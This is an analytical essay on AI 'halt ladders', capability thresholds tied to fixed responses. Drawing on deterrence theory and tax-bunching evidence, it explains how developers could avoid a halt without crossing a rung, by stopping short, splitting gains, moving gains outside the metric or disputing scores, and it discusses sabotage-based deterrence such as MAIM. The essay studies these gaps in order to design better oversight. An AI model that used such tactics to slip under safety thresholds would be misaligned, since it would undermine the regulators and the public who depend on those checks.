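# Staying just below the trigger: salami tactics against AI halt ladders

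## What a trigger ladder is and how it can fail without being crossed

A trigger ladder is an ordered set of thresholds for AI development, each tied in advance to a stronger response than the last. A threshold and its response together form a rung. On the lower rungs, a developer may only have to run more tests. On higher rungs, it must add safeguards before it releases a model. The top rung requires a halt, which means the developer stops training or deploying more capable AI systems until stated conditions are met. Since 2023 a number of AI companies have published ladders for themselves, and others have proposed common ladders for the whole industry or for groups of states. There appears to be no binding international halt ladder so far, so evidence about how one would work has to come from the company frameworks, the proposals, and other fields where regulators have used thresholds for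 decades.

### Why tie a halt to a threshold

A conditional halt could win support from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. People who expect AI to become catastrophically dangerous within a few years and people who don't will not agree to stop now, but they might agree to stop if a model turns out to be able to break into well-defended computer networks on its own. Sceptics give up little by signing because they think that day is far off, and worried people get a stop in the case that worries them. Work on weaker systems can continue in the meantime. A response settled in advance should also be harder to bargain away than one that managers have to choose during a product launch, with a competitor a few weeks behind.

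Competition is also the main argument for a ladder that several developers share. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

### The parts of a rung

A rung has five parts: a hazard, a proxy metric, a test, a judge and a response. In an invented example, the hazard is an AI system that can attack well-protected computer systems with no person guiding it. Nobody can observe that ability directly without letting the system carry out such an attack, so testers measure a proxy metric that stands in for it, here the share of a fixed set of hacking exercises that the model solves. The test is the procedure that produces this number, including how many attempts the model gets and which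 tools it may use. The judge decides whether the model has reached the rung, and the response is what must then happen.

| Rung | Share of exercises solved | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | The developer informs the judge and tests more often |
| 2 | 40% | Outside testers examine the model; the developer tightens security against theft |
| 3 | 60% | No release until the judge accepts the safeguards |
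| 4 | 80% | Halt: no training of more capable models until the judge finds that the stated conditions are met |

Suppose experts think the real danger begins at around 90%. The gap between 80% and 90% is a buffer that allows for test errors and for models improving between tests.

The test matters as much as the metric, since two teams can get different scores from the same model. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But on the ladder above, losing a few points could leave a model at 78% when it should have scored 82%.

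On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the rung it calls Critical for cybersecurity. A model meets that level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

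Astra then got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the result was contaminated, which usually means that test material has got into a model's training data. So its staff built a new set of 20 recent flaws, and experts tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke through the defences of both. On 1 September OpenAI, which was judging its own model, concluded that Astra met the threshold.

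OpenAI's response fell some way short of an open-ended stop. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, tightened the isolation of its research systems, added monitoring and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. It also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) ties the two-week pause partly to a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the public release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. None of this broke the company's rules, which require sufficient safeguards at the Critical level but set no minimum length for a stop, so reaching a "critical threshold" does not necessarily lead to a long halt.

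### The measurement and the danger

Drink-driving law has the same structure. The danger is a driver who reacts too slowly. Police cannot measure that at the roadside, so they measure alcohol in the breath, which usually accompanies slow reactions. But a sober driver who has not slept for thirty hours will pass the test, and a heavy drinker who is barely affected may fail it.

With AI, the gap between a proxy and the danger it stands for can widen quickly. One common proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But developers keep finding better algorithms that get more capability from the same number of operations. Anthropic gives an illustrative baseline year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". After two such years, compute would be 9 times its starting level and effective scale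 81 times, so a rung set at ten times the starting compute would not have been crossed.

Test scores can also go wrong in other ways. Once a model scores 100% on a benchmark, that benchmark cannot show any further improvement. A leaked benchmark makes a model look more capable than it is. In the Astra case, OpenAI noticed the problem and looked for better evidence, but no outside rule or body required it to.

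### The ladders that exist, and the ones on offer

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025. Many of these policies followed the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to write one. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattack and for automated AI research. Eight set out conditions for halting development. Most thresholds are described in words, and METR identifies only xAI and Magic as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. It is harder for a company to keep a model just below a threshold described in words than just below a benchmark score, but the description leaves a great deal to whoever interprets it.

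Anthropic was one of the eight, and its promise has since weakened. Under the original 2023 policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps a list of capability thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research, but adds two columns beside it. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others, and the second lists what it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes that it cannot commit to following the industry column on its own. It does promise to delay development when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, but that promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has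 a significant lead. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models already impose much of the risk. Anthropic also says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Of the five parts, the hazard and the judge are in place, but the test is still largely open.

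Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April 2026 update added a lower set, the Tracked Capability Levels. The framework also has "alert thresholds", which are set below the critical levels to warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment, so they effectively serve as a buffer. When a model trips an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, calling in outside experts "as needed". If the model still seems far from that level and the risk seems acceptable, Google may reset the alert.

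Astra climbed the ladder in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

All three frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and in each the company judges whether its own model has reached a rung. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These rules make it riskier to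 ignore a rung, but developers still decide where to put it.

A non-binding draft international agreement from November 2025 instead draws its lines in training compute, at 10^24 and 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). An inspector could in principle check a count of operations without relying on the developer's own tests, though the arithmetic above shows how poorly the count can track capability.

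The newest proposal came from OpenAI on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on common limits that can loosen as safety methods improve, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that ignored the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh on the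 principle, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real constraint if somebody enforced it, but it is close to fair as a description of the proposal in its current form.

### How a ladder fails with every rung intact

A ladder can fail when a developer crosses a rung and nothing happens, or when a company rewrites a rung before reaching it. Outsiders can see these failures and object. A ladder can also fail even if no developer crosses a rung. The response depends on a test score, which is only a proxy for danger, so a developer can keep adding dangerous capability as long as the score stays below the line. On the four-rung ladder, a model at 79% and a model at 80% are practically the same, yet a developer may build on the first and must halt after the second. Existing frameworks draw similarly sharp lines. Google DeepMind, for example, treats a model that reaches none of its capability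 levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. A developer in a race therefore has a strong incentive to stay at 79%, or to make sure the test shows 79%. The halt then never begins, and the judge has no violation to point to. Students of military deterrence call a closely related strategy the salami tactic, in which a side reaches a forbidden result through steps each too small to provoke the promised response.

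Developers have four ways of staying below the trigger. They can combine them, and most do not require a lie.

- *Stopping short* means ending a training run, or holding a model back, just before it reaches the rung. A driver who knows that the speed camera flashes at 75 drives at 74.
- *Splitting* means breaking one large gain into several small ones, none of which sets off the response by itself. An office manager who needs a signature for any purchase above 1,000 euros orders the same furniture in three lots of 900.
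- *Shifting gains out of the metric* means improving the system in ways that the measured quantity does not record. A landlord under a rent cap leaves the rent alone and starts charging for the parking space.
- *Disputing the result* means contesting a measurement close to the line, so that the response comes late or never. A motorist slightly over the alcohol limit demands proof that the police had calibrated the breathalyser.

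## Salami tactics, red lines and escalation ladders in deterrence theory

Deterrence theory is the study of how one side can stop another from doing something by threatening to respond. Much of it dates from the Cold War, when the United States had promised to defend places far from home, such as West Berlin, and had to decide how to respond to intrusions too minor to be worth a war. A judge with a halt ladder faces a similar problem when a model scores 79% and the response begins at 80%.

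### The child at the water's edge

The phrase "salami tactics" goes back at least to the late 1940s. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces it to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon their own party piece by piece. Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), illustrates the tactic with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and dips both feet, which does not quite count as being in. If nobody objects, the child stands up, with no more of the body under water than before. The child then wades at the same depth, and later slightly deeper, arguing that the walking back and forth averages out. Soon the parent is shouting at the child not to swim out of sight.

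A parent's rule against going in the water distinguishes only between in and out, but a child can wade in gradually. Schelling argued that most commitments have similarly unclear edges, sometimes deliberately. No government would go to war because a few drunken soldiers had wandered over its border, so a promise to defend the border does not apply below some level of offence, and usually nobody knows exactly where that level is. A challenger can probe for it by stopping a convoy or sending a plane across. If it meets resistance, it blames an accident. If it meets none, it does the same on a larger scale, and eventually the intrusion is treated as a right.

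*Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego, describes how the Soviet Union might have captured West Berlin by salami tactics. After some border clashes, a Red Army division moves in to keep things calm. Then the East closes the corridor to the city, citing its sovereignty, and offers to take over supplying the city. At each step, a Western leader could plausibly decide that this was not an invasion, until the Soviets held Berlin.

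Schelling argued that where a minor offence and a major one differ only in amount, a challenger can start with an amount too small to provoke anyone and increase it gradually. Limits based on a difference in kind are harder to get around this way. A country's homeland is one such limit, though Schelling thought that even it loses some of its force when a state surrounds itself with protectorates and territories that are only partly home. Elsewhere in the book he made the same argument about poison gas. A rule of no gas at all leaves little to argue about, while a rule that permits some gas raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances.

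Most numerical rungs on a trigger ladder are limits of degree, and in other regulated fields firms tend to cluster just under such limits. A ban on letting an AI system work on its own successor sounds more like a limit of kind, but whoever enforced it would soon have to decide which tasks count as such work, because AI help with research grows one task at a time, from fixing a line of code to running an experiment.

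### Faits accomplis and the edges of red lines

Deterrence scholars distinguish the salami tactic from the fait accompli. Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that one side imposes without permission, hoping that the other will relent rather than escalate. In his example, an armed criminal meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), threaten to shoot until the man hands it over (coercion), or grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back (a fait accompli). Altman classifies Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as a fait accompli.

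A single fait accompli can be large and can openly cross a red line. Maass reserves the term "salami tactics" for the repeated use of limited faits accomplis, each too small to provoke major retaliation, within a lasting rivalry. On a halt ladder, a developer that trained a model far past the top rung and dared the judge to object would be attempting a fait accompli, and the judge could respond to the violation. If the developer used salami tactics instead, making the same gain in pieces that each stayed below the rung, the judge would have no violation to respond to.

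Both moves shift the burden of starting a fight from the challenger to the defender. Once the challenger has taken what it wanted, the defender has to attack to get it back, and will look like the one who escalated.

States gain territory by fait accompli far more often than by coercive threat. Maass puts the ratio at roughly nine to one, and Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) counts 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016. Altman also lists 36 island grabs since 1918, of which only the Falklands led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36.

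These figures leave out challengers whom red lines deterred, so they don't measure how often red lines fail. They show what challengers choose once they have decided to act. In its introduction to Altman's book *Taking Territory* and the book's newer set of 175 conquest attempts up to 2024, the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College describes a small seizure followed by an effort to avoid war as the main form of conquest today. It also says that miscalculated seizures have started many of the wars since 1945.

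Ladder designers can learn more from where challengers choose to act. In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. He treats a crisis as a search for weak points in the other side's red lines, in which each side takes as much as it can without openly firing first.

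The Berlin Blockade, one of his two cases, followed this pattern on both sides. In 1948 Soviet forces closed the land routes into West Berlin without shooting at anyone. The Western powers could not force their way through without risking the first shot, so they flew in supplies, and Soviet forces could not stop the planes without firing. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a review of a later article by Altman, sorts such moves into outflanking a red line and working in its grey areas. A developer outflanks a rung if it shifts its gains to areas the metric does not measure, and works in a grey area if it disputes a score near the line.

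One objection in the same review is that all this presupposes a defender reluctant to use force. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control at Kargil, in Kashmir, without any overt use of force. India attacked as soon as it detected them, and Pakistan gave up its gains, though American diplomacy also played a part. In 2016, after militants attacked an army camp at Uri, India sent forces across the same line to attack militant camps. This crossed Pakistan's red line on the use of force, but India kept the operation well below the scale that might have brought a nuclear reply. A challenger facing an escalation ladder can likewise accept the response on a low rung in order to stay below a high one. A developer might readily accept outside testers and tighter security if that let it keep working just short of a halt.

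Nuclear programmes are a closer analogy to AI than territory is, because capability in both grows along a scale. Altman and Miller observe that a state trying to stop another from getting the bomb can draw its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and they examine how proliferators exploit the weaknesses of each line. Lebovic (2016), writing about Iran, points out that a red line also permits whatever falls short of it.

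*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes nuclear latency, the underlying capacity to build a weapon, as a spectrum. It might start with a uranium mine and a research reactor and extend to large-scale enrichment, and scholars disagree on what counts as latent. Iran spent years towards the upper end without building a weapon, but the United States and Israel still struck its nuclear programme in June 2025, and a broader campaign followed in 2026. A defender may act before an opponent crosses the most obvious line if it fears where a series of steps is heading.

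### A model of the slices

A small calculation shows when that fear should be enough. A challenger wants something worth 100 to the defender and takes it in four slices of 25. The defender loses 30 by responding. Suppose for now that responding recovers the latest slice and prevents any more.

A defender who considers one slice at a time concedes each one, because conceding it loses 25 and responding loses 30. Over four slices, this defender loses 100 to avoid losing 30. A defender who foresees all four compares 100 with 30 and responds at once. The case for responding weakens as the series goes on, because less remains to save: 75 at the second slice, 50 at the third and 25 at the fourth, when even a defender with foresight would not respond. So a defender who needs to see three slices before recognizing the series recognizes it too late for a response to be worthwhile.

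Usually the defender does not know whether another slice will follow. Let q be the probability that it does. A defender who waits loses 25 now and, with probability q, faces the same choice again and pays 30. Responding now is better when

25 + 30q > 30, or q > 1/6.

A defender who sees even a one-in-five chance of another slice should therefore respond to the first. That looks like a low bar, but the challenger can raise it by cutting thinner. For a slice of size s and a response that costs r, the condition becomes q > 1 − s/r. With r still at 30:

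| Size of each slice | Responding now pays if the chance of another slice is above |
|---|---|
| 25 | 17% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 1 | 97% |

The percentages assume a series with no fixed end, and capping the total stake at 100 changes them by less than a percentage point. A defender facing slices of 1 must be almost certain about the future before responding makes sense.

Maass derived a similar rule. The defender should accept a fait accompli if r > v(i + x), where r is the cost of retaliating, i is the influence lost now, x is the further loss the defender expects, and v is the probability that retaliation reverses the gain. For the defender above, r is 30 and i is 25. If x is 0 and v is 1, it accepts, because 30 exceeds 25. If it expects three more slices, x is 75 and it retaliates, because the right-hand side rises to 100. But if retaliation has only a one-in-four chance of working,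 the right-hand side falls to 25 and the defender accepts, even though it still expects all three slices.

So the tactic depends on some weakness in the defender's position. The defender may doubt that more slices will follow. The response may undo only one slice and leave the challenger free to try again, in which case the defender loses 120 on four responses to save 100 and has no reason to start, even with perfect foresight. Or the defender may be short-sighted. If it gives future losses only a third of their weight, q has to exceed one half instead of one sixth. An official who expects to change jobs before the next slice may give future losses no weight at all.

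The American acquisition of Florida, one of Maass's two case studies, shows several of these. In 1810 President Madison sent an agent to encourage revolt in Spanish West Florida, and annexed the district around Baton Rouge after local rebels had seized the fort there. The United States took Mobile in 1813. Washington blamed each intrusion on private actors or on officers who had exceeded their orders, which gave Spain some reason to hope that each slice was the last. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson took all but one of the remaining Spanish forts, and the next year Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida. Spanish leaders called American conduct "Machiavellian", so they plainly understood it by the end. But their empire was collapsing, and they might have lost the rest of it in a war with the United States. In the model, r was larger than the whole stake, so foresight could not help the defender.

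Russia's annexation of Crimea is a different case, because Moscow probably expected to be punished for it. Maass argues that a challenger may accept punishment if it values the gain enough and thinks a reversal is unlikely. By the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister put the cost of sanctions at more than $100 billion, and Russia kept Crimea. A developer might likewise accept a fine or a short delay in exchange for a slice.

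Maass recommends making retaliation less costly and more varied, for example with sanctions or cyber operations. This works in the model, where even the defender who looks one slice ahead responds every time if a response costs 20 and a slice is worth 25. Another recommendation is to stop the grab from succeeding, which strategists call deterrence by denial. In a later article on international law, Maass (2025) argues that legal responses to aggression short of war should follow the same logic. For AI, denial might mean controlling the supply of chips so that a developer could not carry out a forbidden training run.

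### Concessions that make the next response dearer

The calculation kept the defender's loss from responding at 30 throughout. But in many disputes, the thing at stake also affects who would win a fight over it, so each concession weakens the defender for the next round.

James Fearon, another political scientist, studied this in a 1990s conference paper, *Bargaining Over Objects That Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Two states divide something that affects each side's odds in a war between them, such as high ground on a border. Fearon found that this need not lead to war if power shifts gradually, because at each step the side losing ground prefers one more concession to fighting. War becomes likely when a single concession would shift the balance so far that the gaining side could not credibly promise to leave the other enough afterwards. Maass reports Thomas Chadefaux's objection that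 the peaceful result fails when the two states value the future differently.

In Fearon's smooth case there is no crisis at any stage, and the weaker side can still end up with very little. As a rough illustration using the slice model, suppose each slice the defender gives up adds 10 to what it would lose by responding. Responding would then save 100 and lose 30 at the first slice, save 75 and lose 40 at the second, save 50 and lose 50 at the third, and save 25 and lose 60 at the fourth. The last slice at which responding is clearly worthwhile moves from the third to the second.

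AI capability is probably one of Fearon's objects that influence future bargaining power. A more capable model can speed up the research behind its successor. It also brings in revenue and users, and with them political support. A regulator that could have halted a research prototype without much protest may find two years later that hospitals, banks and its own staff depend on the prototype's successors. By then the danger is greater, but a halt would also cause more disruption.

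### A response that might not come

Schelling also had a remedy for defenders who cannot draw a sharp line. Uncertainty usually invites probing, since the challenger suspects nothing will happen. But if the defender has a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to, small intrusions become less attractive. A defender who cannot set up reliable tripwires might do nearly as well with what Schelling called "an occasional booby trap placed at random".

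Suppose the challenger gains 10 from a slice and loses 100 if the defender responds. A 10% chance of a response means an expected loss of 10, which cancels the gain. If the response also takes the slice back, any chance above about 9% gives the slice a negative expected payoff. The defender can therefore deter slices without responding to most of them.

Cutting thinner slices is safer for the challenger if the defender weighs each slice separately, but much more dangerous if each slice carries a fixed risk of a random response. A challenger who takes 100 units in ten slices, with a 10% risk each time, has about a 35% chance of avoiding any response. With a hundred slices of one unit, at the same risk per slice, the chance is less than one in ten thousand.

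One problem with the remedy is that, once a slice has happened, the defender still loses 30 by punishing a gain of 10 and may prefer to let the slice go. If the challenger expects that, the 10% is not credible. Altman therefore favours tripwires, which are troops stationed where a grab would have to run into them. He cites the Western garrison in Berlin as a precedent but warns that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation. Another problem is that the challenger may misjudge the defender's threshold. Schelling suspected that the Korean War began as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold, and thought the Soviets had misread how much provocation the United States would tolerate in Cuba.

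Under a halt ladder, a court or treaty body can hardly shut down a developer at random for something the rules allow. It could choose developers at random for full assessments without warning, and respond only to what it finds. That would catch a developer hiding a gain, but would do little about one that stays openly at 79%. The response also has to be large enough. If a developer loses less from a two-week pause, like OpenAI's during Astra's development, than it gains from the slice, even the certainty of a pause will not deter it.

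### Kahn's ladder and a halt ladder

The image of a ladder comes from the same period. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, set out an "escalation ladder" of 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965). The lowest is an "ostensible crisis", in which the two sides act as though there were a crisis without quite believing in one. Higher rungs include formal declarations, shows of force, conventional war and then the limited use of nuclear weapons, and the top rung is "spasm or insensate war". Thresholds divide the rungs into groups, and the best known is the first use of a nuclear weapon. The thresholds mostly mark differences in kind, much as Schelling would have wanted.

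Each rung on Kahn's ladder is a level of conflict, and nobody has promised a response when the other side reaches it. Either side can climb to put pressure on the other, skip rungs or come back down, so the ladder is a map of the choices open to both. On a halt ladder, only the developer's capability climbs, and a judge applies a schedule of responses fixed in advance. Capability usually climbs because building better models is the developer's business, and a developer that moves from the second rung to the third has not threatened anyone by doing so.

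This difference affects what slicing achieves. In Kahn's setting, a state that stays under a threshold avoids a fight, and its opponent may do the same and take something in return. A RAND report that reprints Kahn's ladder describes how Russia, China and Iran have exploited American thresholds for major war through measures ranging from negotiation to assassination. The United States could answer with measures of its own because it is not bound to a fixed reply. But a halt judge with one prescribed response per rung must apply rung 3 at a score of 79%, however worrying the model is.

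### Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

One proposal for AI combines the two kinds of ladder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI states, and that keeping it stable will take clearly communicated escalation ladders, data centres far from cities and some transparency about what happens inside those data centres.

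The responses in MAIM rise step by step, as on Kahn's escalation ladder, and one side's progress triggers them, as on a halt ladder. With no common judge, each state watches its rival and decides for itself.

Critics of MAIM object that it lacks clear red lines that a rival could observe. A "bid for dominance" is a purpose, which satellite images cannot show. A rival might see a new building, a larger order of chips or a somewhat better model, but each of these can look like ordinary business. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but there is no comparable signal that an AI project has become a danger to other states. Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of this, listing both defining escalation thresholds and surveillance of rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, their term for open-ended problems with no purely technical fix.

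Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examined a similar arrangement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. They think it stays stable only while states can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. They add that projects would need security strong enough to keep their models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and interfere. They list "ambiguous stability" among the drawbacks and rate the risk of war as high.

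The slice model suggests that MAIM could fail in two opposite ways. A covert cyberattack has few downsides for the state that launches it, perhaps fewer than accepting a slice, so a state might use one early and often. But the rival can restart a spoiled training run a few weeks later, so the attack undoes only one slice and the series continues. Bombing a data centre would set the project back further, but no state would accept the consequences over one slightly better model. A rival that moves in small steps could therefore make a lot of progress without being stopped by cyberattacks or provoking a bombing.

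Or the watching state may believe that the series will end in its permanent subjection. Then x in Maass's rule is enormous, and almost any hint of progress justifies an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race for the same reason, since states that expect AI to bring decisive superiority have an incentive to strike before a rival gets there. They still see cooperation and carefully crafted deterrence as possible alternatives to racing. It is hard to say how carefully anyone could craft deterrence without an observable line.

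Covert sabotage resembles Schelling's random booby trap, since the target never knows whether the next run will fail. But large training runs also fail by accident. An engineer who finds corrupted data may blame the software and try again, and a trap can't deter someone who doesn't know it exists. To deter anyone, the saboteur would have to admit the sabotage, at least privately, and would then lose much of the safety of secrecy.

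### Where the analogy gives out

Deterrence theory assumes that a challenger using salami tactics wants the whole of what is forbidden, as Madison wanted Florida and the child wants to swim. An AI developer may want nothing forbidden. For example, it might improve its coding assistant because customers pay for that, and the assistant might also become better at breaking into computers. Whether such steps are wrong is a separate question.

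Ordinary progress also changes what is uncertain in the model. A defender in a territorial dispute is unsure whether another slice will come. In AI, nearly everyone expects a next model, so q is close to 1 and, by the arithmetic above, a judge should respond to the first slice. Judges do not, because they are unsure whether the series leads to anything dangerous. Waiting for evidence of that seems reasonable, but the same reason to wait a little longer applies at each step.

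Seized territory can also be returned to its owner, whereas the people who built an AI model still know how to build it after a judge orders the developer to withdraw or delete it. The v in Maass's rule is therefore low for slices already taken, and a halt mainly affects later ones.

The enforcer may also benefit from the slices. Maass's model treats influence as zero-sum, with the rival losing whatever the challenger gains, and Maass suggests further work on cases where the two sides value a gain differently. AI is such a case, because a government that could halt a developer also collects its taxes and may use its models for defence. Suppose each slice does the enforcer 25 units of harm by adding danger and brings it 10 units of benefit. The net loss is 15, and the chance of another slice needed to justify a response rises from one in six to one in two. With 20 units of benefit, it rises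 to five in six. With 25 or more, the enforcer has no reason to stop any single slice, however many it expects.

This matters most for company frameworks, because a company that judges its own model gets most of the benefit from each slice and bears only part of the danger. For example, Google DeepMind can reset its own alert thresholds. A reset may often be the right decision, but the same company is both setting the limit and testing it, so theories about deterring an opponent are of little use.

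## Stopping just under a numerical line

Tax economists have far more data on people who stop short of a limit than anyone has on AI developers. They can explain this behavior without assuming rivalry or bad faith, because a taxpayer or company only has to notice that going a little further would suddenly cost a lot more.

A point where a rule's burden jumps like this is called a notch. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, a review of the field, separates notches from kinks, where the burden only starts to rise faster. Most income taxes have kinks, so someone who earns one euro above the edge of a bracket pays the higher rate on that euro alone. Pakistan's income tax had notches, which Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*. Each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, and at 300,000 rupees the rate for self-employed people rose by 2.5 percentage points,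 so earning one more rupee cost them about 7,500 rupees in tax. The top rung of a trigger ladder is also a notch, since a developer may keep training at 79% but must stop at 80%.

### Who stops at the line

Suppose a line sits at 100, each unit of capability is worth 1 to a developer, and crossing the line brings a one-time penalty of 15. A developer that would have gone to 108 without the rule gets 93 if it crosses and 100 if it stops at the line, so it stops.

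| Preferred level without the rule | Payoff from crossing | Payoff from stopping at 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 89 | 100 | Stops |
| 112 | 97 | 100 | Stops |
| 115 | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| 120 | 105 | 100 | Crosses |

Every developer whose preferred capability level lies between 100 and 115 stops at 100. If there is one developer for each unit of capability, about 15 stop at the line and none stop just above it. Economists call this bunching.

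A larger penalty makes more developers stop just below the line. If the penalty is 60, every developer who would otherwise have gone as far as 160 stops. Developers respond to the penalty they expect, so doubts about enforcement reduce the number who stop. If they think a penalty of 15 has only a one-in-three chance of being enforced, the expected penalty is 5, and only those who would otherwise have landed between 100 and 105 stop. A halt costs a developer much more than an audit, so if developers believe the halt will be enforced, they should cluster most just below the top rung.

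### Measuring the crowd

Nobody can observe where people would have ended up without a rule, so economists estimate it. Kleven and Waseem used about a million Pakistani tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. They sorted taxpayers into narrow income bands, set aside the bands around each notch, fitted a smooth curve through the rest and extended it across the gap. Bunching is the number of taxpayers just below the notch beyond what the curve predicts. A shortfall just above the notch shows where those people would otherwise have been.

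Kleven and Waseem found a surplus of taxpayers below every notch they could measure well, and a bigger surplus where the tax jump was bigger. Just above each notch is a range where a person could work less and still take home more by dropping back to the line. But between 50% and 80% of the self-employed people in that range stayed there, as did about 90% of wage earners. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to taxpayers who did not know about the notch or did not pay attention to it. A large AI developer has lawyers and only a few models to think about, so it probably would not overlook a threshold.

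People bunch more at a threshold when they control the number being measured. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching in American tax returns at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could explain this. AI developers largely set their training compute in advance, so they can stop very close to a compute line. Test scores are harder to aim at, because nobody knows exactly how a model will score before training it.

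Crowding near a threshold can also have innocent causes. Nearly 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported their income in whole thousands of rupees, and the tax notches were also at round numbers. To estimate how much of the crowd was avoiding tax, Kleven and Waseem therefore first had to check how many people reported round incomes where the tax did not change, such as 250,000 rupees.

### Firms, cars and warships

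A French company with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied about 200,000 manufacturing firms and found a steep drop in their number between 49 and 50 employees. Of the firms at 49, 12% stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those at 47 and 2% of those at 52. Firms just below the line were also unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some of them could have grown. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at about 3.4% of national output, given that French wages are slow to fall.

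Those headcounts came from the employers' own tax returns. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) rebuilt them from payroll records using the same definition of headcount, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Payroll records are harder to falsify because errors bring heavy fines. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than their payroll showed rose from about 50% to about 70% around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, and firms with 51 tended to leave out two. Under-reporting seems to have helped firms avoid works councils, because the share with an active one jumped from about 25% to 60% once the *declared* headcount passed 49.

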